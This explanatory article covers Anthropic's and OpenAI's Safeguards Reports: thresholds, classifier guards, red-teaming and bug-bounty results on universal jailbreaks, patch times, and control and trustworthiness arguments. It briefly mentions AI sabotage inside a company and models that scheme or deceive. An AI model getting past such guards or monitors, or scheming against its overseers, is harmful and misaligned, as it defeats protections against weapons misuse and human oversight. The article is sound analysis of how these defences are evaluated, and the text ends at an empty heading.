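# The Safeguards Report: how Anthropic argues that its required AI protections are in place

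## What is a Safeguards Report, and where did the format come from?

A Safeguards Report is a document in which an AI company argues, with evidence, that the protections its own safety policy requires for a powerful model are in place and good enough. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2024 in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI adopted a document of the same name in April 2025, and Anthropic published a redacted Safeguards Report the following month. Since February 2026, Anthropic has built its policy around a broader document, the Risk Report. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company still commits to "maintain or improve on" the protections it defended in 2025.

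### Thresholds and standards

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) centres on a promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safety and security measures keep the risk at an acceptable level. A Capability Threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a model needs stronger protection. The Required Safeguards are the protections Anthropic must then have in place. Anthropic expresses them as AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, which are sets of technical and operational measures numbered loosely after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens.

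In October 2024, every Anthropic model operated under the ASL-2 Standard. At that level, the company publishes a description of each significant new model, trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs automated detection of misuse, and maintains security that can stop most opportunistic attackers. At the next level, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard covers misuse by people with access to the model, including Anthropic's own employees. The ASL-3 Security Standard covers theft of the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. A thief with the weights can run the model without any of the company's protections.

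Anthropic set two thresholds, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for AI research. A model crosses the CBRN threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. This help is measured against what the same people could achieve with funding, up to a year and the online resources of 2023. Crossing this threshold requires both ASL-3 standards. A model crosses the AI research threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it speeds up AI development so much that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the 2018–2024 average. Crossing this threshold requires at least the ASL-3 Security Standard, and Anthropic expected to need more.

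### One report on the model, another on its protections

In its glossary, Anthropic defines a Safeguards Report as "a document attesting that the implemented safeguards meet an ASL-N Standard", where N is the number of the level. Anthropic uses a Capability Report to argue that a model is far enough below every relevant threshold to stay under its current standard. When a model may not be far enough below, Anthropic uses a Safeguards Report to argue that the protections are sufficient for it.

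These arguments need different tests. For a Capability Report, Anthropic has to assume that theft and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's protections) can happen, so its staff test what versions of the model without safety training can do. For a Safeguards Report, they have to test the whole system as an attacker would encounter it, including the model's refusals, the filters and the people who respond to alarms.

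The policy's glossary and main text describe the report slightly differently. In the glossary, Anthropic describes a report on the "planned implementation" of the safeguards and their "expected effectiveness". In Section 4.3, it promises to document the implementation and make "an affirmative case" that it has satisfied the requirements. The difference points to a limit in the evidence. Before a launch, nobody has seen the safeguards work in public use, so much of the case has to be a forecast from tests.

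### From doubt to decision

Anthropic runs its full set of tests on a model once it is notably more capable than the last model tested in full. That means a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method), or six months of accumulated refinements. If the results do not let the company show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold, it acts as though the model has crossed it, which starts the process that leads to a Safeguards Report. Anthropic foresaw that this uncertainty might last a substantial time. A Safeguards Report may therefore mean only that the company can no longer rule a threshold out, not that anyone has found the model to be dangerous.

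Staff then compile a Safeguards Report for each Required Safeguard, with recommendations on deployment. On a plain reading, a model at the CBRN threshold needs one case about misuse and one about theft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether each case succeeds. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, as RSO.

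Anthropic also commits to seeking comments on each report from inside and outside the company. Ordinarily, these comments also cover the two executives' conclusions and are meant to improve later assessments. For "high-stakes issues", the executives will "likely" ask for comments before they decide.

If they choose to go ahead, they must first share their decision with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside Anthropic's management that the company consults on changes to the policy. Neither body has a vote on the deployment under this procedure. In Section 4.3, Anthropic lists the documents that accompany the decision: the Capability Report, the internal feedback and any external feedback. The list omits the Safeguards Report, although that report is the subject of the section and, according to the glossary, both bodies receive both kinds of report. This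 is probably a copying error, since the sentence is nearly identical to one in the section on capability decisions.

Anthropic must also run a follow-up capability assessment before deployment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4 protections. In October 2024, it had not yet defined the thresholds for that level. After the executives approve the ASL-3 safeguards, they must revisit and re-approve them at least once a year.

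If the case fails, Anthropic restricts deployment and further scaling. The mildest response is an interim measure that gives the same assurance as the standard but is quicker to implement. Anthropic might block certain answers, send questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model, or move the weights to an isolated network. The chief executive and the RSO approve such measures and share their plan with the Board and the LTBT. If no interim measure is adequate, Anthropic must replace the model with one below the threshold or, where the weakness lies in security, delete the weights. It must also pause training any equally or more capable model until it meets the ASL-3 Security Standard. Once it meets that standard, training may continue even if the company has not met the Deployment Standard, which covers protection against misuse. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher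 steps.

### The eleven criteria

The Deployment Standard requires Anthropic's measures to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic breaks this requirement into seven criteria.

1. The company must make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways in which someone could catastrophically misuse the deployed system, and must revise the map over time.
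2. It must build several layers of defence, so that a later layer can catch what an earlier one lets through.
3. Its red-teaming (paid or invited attempts to break the protections) must show that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other tools they have.
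4. It must show that it will find and fix jailbreaks and other breaches quickly enough to keep them from giving an attacker meaningful help.
5. It must state in advance what evidence would show that the system is running within the accepted range of risk, and must set up a regular review.
6. It must set rules for when trusted users may have a version with weaker safeguards, and must show that other controls make up the difference.
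7. It must document how its models meet all of these criteria when they run on a partner's systems.

The red-teaming criterion calls for most of the empirical evidence, and it is also the least specific. Anthropic sets no number of hours, level of access or pass mark, arguing that a sensible pass mark depends on how well it monitors use and how fast it can respond to a jailbreak. An attack that works only occasionally, or that yields only modestly useful information, would not by itself put the company in breach. The layered defence was easier to describe in advance, and on its policy page Anthropic (2026) keeps its non-binding plans from October 2024: access controls, classifiers that read prompts and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for detecting and patching jailbreaks.

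For the Security Standard, Anthropic asks whether it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It defines "most attackers" to include criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic and roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources, because its further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase what these attackers can do. Version 2.0 also excluded highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, and in May 2025 Anthropic extended this exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general in version 2.2.

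The company must meet four security criteria. First, it must model the threats to its weights, linking likely attackers to the assets they would want and the routes they could take. Second, it must align its controls with industry security frameworks. These controls cover access to the weights, the integrity of software and hardware, monitoring for intruders, and staffing, with 5–10% of employees expected to work in security and related areas. Third, it must develop plans for audits, including independent checks and tests by expert red-teamers, and for sharing the findings with management. Plans can satisfy this criterion before any audit is complete. Fourth, it must document how models on partners' systems meet the same criteria.

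### From a list of measures to an argument

The idea of a responsible scaling policy comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. METR wanted a good policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, the response if capabilities outrun the protections, and accountability, including a way for stakeholders to verify that the company keeps its commitments. It saw these policies as a first step companies could take on their own and did not want them to replace regulation.

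Anthropic (2023) adopted version 1.0 of its policy a week before METR's post appeared, credited the framework to the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. That version had no Safeguards Report. For ASL-3 it had something closer to a checklist. Anthropic expected world-class experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" red-teaming the model on each subject. It would keep the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days and patch dangerous vulnerabilities promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. An appendix listed a full set of security measures. The RSO would report to the Board and the LTBT on progress each quarter.

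Version 2.0 omits most of those figures. In its changelog, Anthropic explains that it now specifies the standard to reach and the requirements for meeting it, rather than particular safeguards, so that it can adapt as its understanding improves. It justifies the new reports in two lines, saying that gathering all the available evidence about a model's capabilities should give decision makers a more complete picture of the risk and make it easier to get feedback on the company's work. This explains the Capability Report better than it explains the Safeguards Report. The change in the standards is probably the better explanation for the Safeguards Report, because once a policy no longer lists the measures, somebody has to argue that the chosen measures achieve the result.

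Older industries had made the same move decades before. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport once meant following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. The safety case emerged as the alternative. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The system is assumed to be unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of a safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

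Work on applying the format to advanced AI sped up in 2024. In March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds in *Safety Cases* (2024). An inability argument is that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. To support it, testers work out how someone might cause one, design tasks that stand in for the necessary steps, and show that the model fails at them even after training on those tasks. A control argument is that the model could cause a catastrophe, but measures around it prevent this and neither the model nor its users can evade them. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could do harm but reliably behaves well. A deference argument relies on credible AI advisers vouching for other AI systems. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models grow more powerful.

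In these terms, a Capability Report is an inability argument. A Safeguards Report is mostly a control argument, with some trustworthiness mixed in, because the refusals that a company trains into its model are part of the defence. This close fit does not show that Anthropic derived its reports from these categories. In its announcement, Anthropic describes its way of documenting assessments as "inspired by" procedures "such as safety case methodologies", but does not credit a particular paper. Feakins and colleagues write that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to the work of Clymer, Buhl and their co-authors in their safety frameworks. The paper by Buhl and colleagues may have influenced later versions, but it came out in the same month as version 2.0, too late to have done much to shape it.

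Anthropic's interest in the method also predates the Safeguards Report. When the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) announced a research programme on safety cases in August 2024, it pointed out that Anthropic had already included "affirmative cases" in its early sketch of ASL-4. AISI started the programme because it thought that capability tests were enough for existing models, which lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, but that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument.

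A Safeguards Report is partly a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues use the term. They hold that a developer must show more than that it followed its own safety framework. It must also justify the framework by explaining why following it keeps the risk acceptable. Anthropic's Safeguards Report argues that the measures meet the ASL-3 Standard, and the procedure does not require a new defence of the standard itself. But the deployment criteria concern results, so the report still includes much of the substance of a safety case. It lacks a figure for acceptable risk. In their illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a yearly probability of one in ten million of an event that kills a thousand people or more. Anthropic uses the terms "highly unlikely" and "greatly increases", which leave far more to the judgement of the two executives.

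The format's origin in safety cases is also limited evidence that it works. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases, although most practitioners consider them effective, and that critics say they give false assurance. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. They argue that aerospace systems are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout development, rather than because they passed crash tests at the end, and that a safety case should accompany a system from the start of development until its retirement. They are criticizing research on AI safety cases, but part of their objection also applies to the Safeguards Report. None of the seven deployment criteria requires Anthropic to defend its choices about what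 to train a model on, although the criteria on monitoring and repair and the yearly re-approval do extend the case beyond launch.

AISI developed a similar format for misuse safeguards, without linking it to Anthropic's. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* dates from before the institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Under these principles, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessment, and combines all this in a written justification. AISI wanted third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence, and it saw value in inviting them to criticize the justification and in publishing a redacted version. The principles don't cover model theft, so they correspond only to the deployment half of a Safeguards Report. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations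 actionable* later developed this work into a full example of a safety case for misuse safeguards.

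## What did the first published report argue, and how strong was its evidence?

Anthropic first used the format in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard. It had not established that the model crossed the CBRN threshold. In a trial of planning tasks related to biological weapons, people using Opus 4 without safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as people using only the internet, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The company's mark for the threshold was 2.8 times. Anthropic still could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that these protections would prevent misuse.

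### From "robust" to universal jailbreaks

Anthropic begins by interpreting the Deployment Standard's requirement that it be robust to persistent attempts at misuse. It says nobody can give a well-grounded estimate of the chance that AI helps someone build and use such a weapon, so it reads the requirement qualitatively, as a duty to identify the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in the way. Anthropic acknowledges that others could read the standard more strictly, as a demand to guard against every path or stop every attempt. It rejects those readings because the policy calls for proportionate measures and provides for repairing breaches, which implies that some will occur.

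That answers a demand for perfection, but a significant obstacle can be far from perfect. It can still leave a determined attacker a fair chance of success, whereas the red-teaming criterion requires success to be "highly unlikely."

Anthropic then assumes that people without expertise would need weeks or months for such a project and would have to return to the model dozens of times. It developed this assumption with experts from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A single leaked answer would be of little use to such attackers. They would need a "highly effective universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that gets past the protections on most questions in a dangerous field and still gets detailed, correct answers. In May 2025, anyone could find such jailbreaks for most AI models with an internet search.

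The rest of the case depends on this assumption, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal. The company concedes that a novice might get a usable plan from a short session and carry it out without further help. It has no confident view on how likely this is and leaves it out of its main analysis. It says it designed the protections to block brief requests too, but is less confident that they work in those cases. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says the measures are not intended to defend against non-universal jailbreaks.

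Anthropic's defence has several layers. The first is training the model to refuse, and the second is a set of classifier guards, separate AI models that block dangerous inputs and outputs. A companion report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes how staff built the guards with a method called Constitutional Classifiers. Staff wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into three categories: prohibited, permissible but related to the threat, and clearly permissible. They then generated artificial examples of each category and trained the guards on them. At launch the guards covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covers all CBRN weapons.

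The other layers are meant to find and close holes. Slower monitors go over past conversations, outside firms search forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and a bug bounty pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expects it can often fix a hole in 1–10 days by adjusting the guards, while deeper flaws might take weeks or months. Customers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption from the guards, and staff vet applicants by hand.

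Anthropic concludes that publicly known universal jailbreaks, the route it considers most important, will rarely be available. It also judges six other routes unlikely, including a jailbreak that an attacker finds alone or buys, an abused exemption, stolen weights, and innocent-looking questions that add up to something dangerous. It gives reasons for these judgments but no figures.

### How hard were the guards to beat?

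The largest test was a public challenge in which Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight dangerous questions out of a guarded model. A grading system gave them feedback on each attempt. Of the 339 people who got past the guards on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Even after getting seven answers, nobody got the last one in under three hours of active work.

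This result supports the claim that a universal jailbreak takes skill and persistence. The feedback makes the result stronger, because a real attacker without expertise would have nobody to confirm which answers were right. But 339 people did get one dangerous answer, which matters a lot if the assumption about attackers is wrong. Also, 50 hours is not long for a skilled person who has months.

The guards in the challenge also differed from the ones Anthropic deployed. Anthropic had trained the earlier guards to block questions about chemical weapons, which the guards on Opus 4 did not cover at first. The deployed guards are smaller models, and Anthropic meant them to block fewer harmless requests, which may make them easier to get past. The company acknowledges these differences and warns that the deployed system might be less robust than the results imply.

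Anthropic also cites an earlier study, *Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma and colleagues (2025), in which 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most questions. But 3,000 hours among 405 people is about seven hours each, less than a quarter of the time the fastest of the four successful attackers later needed. Although some participants surely spent far longer, the total probably overstates how persistent the testing was.

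Anthropic ran recorded attacks against both generations of guards to connect this evidence with the system it was about to launch. The attacks came from a bug bounty on an early version, and staff kept those that had drawn out at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. The system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of them and the release candidate blocked 98.3%, so about a quarter as many got through. In another test, staff applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions to produce about 10,000 examples, and the guards blocked 99.7%. These are good results against old attacks, but a fixed set of prompts can't reproduce how an attacker learns from each refusal and tries something else.

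Anthropic gives the fewest details about the most relevant test. Before launch, bounty hunters attacked the ASL-3 protections on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. They and other red-teamers found several ways to extract dangerous information. Anthropic writes that the answers were badly degraded in most cases, "but this has varied", and that it had identified effective fixes. It does not publish how many people took part, how long they worked or how often they succeeded, so outsiders cannot compare the result with that of the public challenge.

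### How much does a jailbreak give away?

Anthropic also argues that even a successful jailbreak tends to make the model less useful. In the public challenge, the grading system scored each answer for the details it contained, and Anthropic compared the successful jailbreaks with a helpful-only model, a version without safety training or guards. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers averaged between 59% and 75% of the helpful-only score. On the other question they scored higher, 4.8 against 4.4, yet Anthropic calls the helpful-only score "consistently much higher". Anthropic also points out that the attackers moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they were not trying to match the helpful-only model, which is a good reason to discount the gap.

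A small experiment tested the same idea more directly. Twenty-four people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience spent up to 16 hours planning a dangerous biological task. Eight had only the internet, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The helpful-only group did significantly better than both other groups, and Anthropic found no significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet group.

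The helpful-only group's lead is the stronger finding. It indicates that this jailbreak made the model much less useful, even though the jailbreak group had three days instead of two to make up for technical trouble. The comparison with the internet group is much weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests when it writes in a caption that people with the jailbreak "performed no better". With eight people in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large, so the test could have missed real help from the jailbreak. To show that the jailbreak gave no help, Anthropic would have had to decide in advance how small a difference is negligible, and then recruit enough people to rule out anything bigger. The company calls the results preliminary and warns against assuming that other jailbreaks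 degrade the model in the same way.

### How long would a jailbreak stay open?

Since Anthropic expects people to find jailbreaks, its case depends on how fast it can fix them. To test this, staff took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them by date. They had language models write variations on the earlier attacks and trained the guards on these. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating a new guard took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, although deploying it could add days. Anthropic also reports that the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

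Splitting the data by date is a sensible way to simulate future attacks. But both halves came from the same body of red-teaming, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a new method would. In the companion report, Anthropic acknowledges that retraining helps less against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

Anthropic then forecasts that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", which allows up to 6–12 days of access over a 60-day project. How much this would help an attacker depends on how those days are spread out. If each repair takes five days, the forecast allows a new public jailbreak every 25 to 50 days, so the project would have one or two five-day openings. The attacker could easily make dozens of queries in five days, but would have to save up questions for the next opening and could not get help whenever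 a problem arose. That is an obstacle, and arguably a significant one, but under this forecast the attacker could still get much of the persistent help that Anthropic set out to prevent. The company counts on the poorer quality of jailbroken answers to lower the risk further. It says it can consider costlier measures if jailbreaks turn out to be available far more often.

The monitoring criterion requires Anthropic to state evidence in advance, and the forecast is also the closest the company comes to doing so. Anthropic lists other things to watch, such as leaked credentials and the number of active bounty hunters, but sets no limits for them. If a change could materially weaken the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

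### Security and the change on insiders

Anthropic's policy also required a report on security, but the company appears to have published only the one on deployment. In February 2026, it still referred to "the Safeguards Report we published in May 2025", in the singular. Anthropic's policy only promised the public summaries, so an unpublished security report may exist. The public account of security is a section of the companion report.

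In that section, Anthropic describes some of its more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires. Staff devices block unapproved software. A more unusual control, which Anthropic calls preliminary, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives the security team a chance to notice. Security and related roles made up 5.2% of Anthropic's staff, just inside the 5–10% expected under its policy. The section mostly describes measures and gives little evidence of how well they work. Anthropic mentions audits and simulated attacks without giving detailed results, and its remaining tasks include reducing exceptions to its controls and ways around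 them.

Eight days before it activated these protections, Anthropic narrowed the standard they had to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders in version 2.2 of its policy. This is Anthropic's term for any insider who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. On its policy page, Anthropic calls the change a "minor revision". It argues that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people with unguarded access, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and that the few employees capable of theft hardly affect the risk. At the AI research threshold, it expects the danger to come mainly from sabotage by AI systems inside the company.

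Critics objected that the exclusion might cover much of the technical staff, since Anthropic does not say how many people can request access or what counts as a system that processes weights. They also pointed out that criminals often break in through an employee's account, so it is hard to be highly protected against criminal gangs without protecting against misuse of those accounts. The requirement for a second person's approval partly answers this, because one hijacked account should not be enough. Anthropic's reasoning about theft is less convincing. The Safeguards Report considers a thief who makes an unguarded copy widely available, which would create the large numbers of users that Anthropic associates with jailbreaks. Anthropic judges this unlikely, partly because it expects to notice the copy and shut it down.

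The timing also led critics to suspect that Anthropic could not meet the old standard. No public evidence establishes what its security could withstand in May 2025. But in February 2026, Anthropic gave a different reason for leaving out sophisticated insiders and state attackers, saying that defending against them requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". If Anthropic had not achieved that level of security by then, it probably had not done so before the standard changed nine months earlier.

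Anthropic's published defence of the insider change is in its changelog. Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) includes a company spokesperson's response to a related complaint, that Anthropic had dropped a promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, and pointed out that changes need the Board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

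### What later testing showed

The forecast about public jailbreaks held up at first. By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak against the guards since their launch. Its intelligence contractors had found none in private spaces either, although Anthropic admits that they may have failed to get into the right ones. More than 100 people a month were attacking the system through the bounty, which by then paid up to $45,000. They and outside testers did find jailbreaks that never became public, and these took longer to fix than Anthropic had planned for. The retraining experiment had therefore made repair look faster than it was in practice. The lack of public jailbreaks also depended partly on people reporting what they found.

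Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring, because it had not found the results "actionable enough". One life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the guards. Government users with security clearances could use Claude on isolated networks without the guards, and Anthropic did not monitor what they did there. Anthropic had tightened the rules for large organisations in November 2025 by granting exemptions to individual employees instead of the whole organisation.

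Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes an improved system in which a probe that needs little computation screens all traffic by checking the model's internal activity. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation. The system had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company had tested and required about 1% more computation. Nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

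Attacks have become faster too. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an automated red-teaming system, which it had compared with human bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of production guards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic can use such a system to find vulnerabilities sooner. But an attacker with a comparable system would no longer need 50 hours of skilled human work, although they would have to run it without Anthropic noticing.

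Anthropic also failed to apply the guards everywhere. In August 2026 it disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million chats with its models over eleven months without the biological guards, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the Safeguards Report, Anthropic had said it expected outages of the output guards that let harmful answers through to be rare, and that it would treat such an outage as somewhat worse than an available universal jailbreak. It had also promised to check whether it could still provide the guards across its products. The gap involved contractors rather than the general public, but the 2025 tests measured only how well the guards worked when they were on.

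Later misuse cases are also relevant to the assumption about attackers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes biological misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) identifies the people it blocked as scientists, whereas Anthropic's 2025 argument focuses on people without expertise. These reports do not show that anyone got past the ASL-3 protections, because the misuse involved several Claude models and Anthropic kept some of its models under ASL-2 protections. But a trained scientist may need far fewer answers than a novice, and Anthropic had said in 2025 that its protection was weaker against attackers who need only a little help.

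## How does OpenAI's Safeguards Report differ?

OpenAI adopted the format six months after Anthropic introduced it. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models, pairs a Capabilities Report with a Safeguards Report and acknowledges in a footnote that this "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safeguards Report was new, while the Capabilities Report was a new name for OpenAI's existing Preparedness Scorecard.

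OpenAI also changed how it tests protections. It used to re-run its capability tests on the protected model, but it now calls that approach "flawed" and assesses each safeguard instead. It does not explain the flaw, but a likely one is that a fixed test, like Anthropic's recorded attacks, cannot adapt when the model refuses.

The policy concerns severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could cause it: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if its abilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm. It reaches the Critical threshold if they create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model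 also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is close to Anthropic's CBRN threshold, but OpenAI measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic uses those available in 2023. OpenAI's tracked categories also don't include nuclear or radiological weapons.

### What the report must contain

To choose safeguards, OpenAI's staff first identify the plausible ways in which a deployment could lead to severe harm. They match each one with safeguards, then pick a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a level it has to reach. The Safeguards Report should include:

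- the ways in which severe harm could occur, each mapped to the safeguards and security controls against it
- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the risk that remains
- any notable limitations of this information

OpenAI distinguishes harm by malicious users from harm by a misaligned model acting on its own. It can use three claims to argue that its safeguards work against malicious users. Robustness means users cannot get dangerous help from the model, for example because its refusals withstand jailbreaks. Usage monitoring means that when the model does help, people or automated monitors stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. Trust-based access means the people who can use the model will not use it for severe harm.

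OpenAI requires "one or more" of these claims for every plausible known route to harm. A single strong claim could therefore be enough, whereas Anthropic's criteria require several layers of defence. In its announcement, OpenAI links the report to its principle of defence in depth, but it sets no minimum number of layers.

Against a misaligned model, OpenAI lists five claims:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task autonomously.
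- It consistently applies human values in unfamiliar situations and shows minimal signs of deception or scheming.
- It reliably follows instructions, and those instructions rule out the routes to severe harm.
- People and other AI systems watch its actions and stop harmful ones.
- It lacks the access or permissions it would need.

These claims closely match the categories that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024. The claim about autonomy is an inability argument, the claims about values and instructions are trustworthiness arguments, and the claims about oversight and access are control arguments.

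It is less clear when OpenAI must make such a case. Its policy includes a table of abilities that it is still studying, one of which is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI's potential response in that entry, for a model with "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories", is to "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report". The entry's place in the table suggests that the model must also have long-range autonomy, though the quoted words alone would cover any model with High capability in biology. In the list of safeguards for each tracked category, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment at High only for cybersecurity, and only before large-scale internal deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by the critic ailabwatch, also lists this protection only under cybersecurity, but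 qualifies it with "probably".

### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews both reports. If it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it can recommend deployment. It can also ask for more evidence on how well the safeguards work. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions of deployment.

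The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the SAG's participation. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, whose decisions are final within the group. The Board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the Board can reverse a decision.

| | Anthropic (versions 2.0–2.2) | OpenAI (version 2) |
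|---|---|---|
| Test | The ASL-3 Standard, with seven deployment criteria and four security criteria | A judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Remaining risk | No separate assessment required | Assessment required, with no scale or limit |
| Threats at this level | Misuse and theft | Misuse, theft and, in some cases, misalignment |
| Advice | Comments from inside and outside the company | The SAG, with outside opinions optional |
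| Decision | Chief executive and RSO, who inform the Board and the LTBT | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the Board can overrule |
| Publication | Summaries of the reports | Information about the safeguards, which OpenAI may redact or summarize |
| A competitor with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | OpenAI may lower its own but must stay more protective than the competitor |

Anthropic's fixed criteria give outsiders more to check. For example, one criterion is that Anthropic repairs jailbreaks quickly, so readers can check whether it has shown this. OpenAI gives examples of evidence in an appendix, including the time it takes to patch a jailbreak, but warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. The difference is smaller than it seems, because Anthropic's red-teaming criterion also leaves much to judgement.

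OpenAI has the better rule on remaining risk because its staff have to directly address how much danger is left once the defences are in place. A company can satisfy a list of criteria without considering that. But OpenAI's rule has no scale or limit, so a sentence calling the risk low might be enough.

The rules for lowering safeguards in response to competitors also differ in strictness. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy let the company lower its Required Safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate. To lower its own safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released such a system, establish that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also share information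 to show that its safeguards are still more protective than the competitor's.

These conditions may be avoidable, though. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A careless competitor could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look adequate without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements or announcing anything.

### What OpenAI has published

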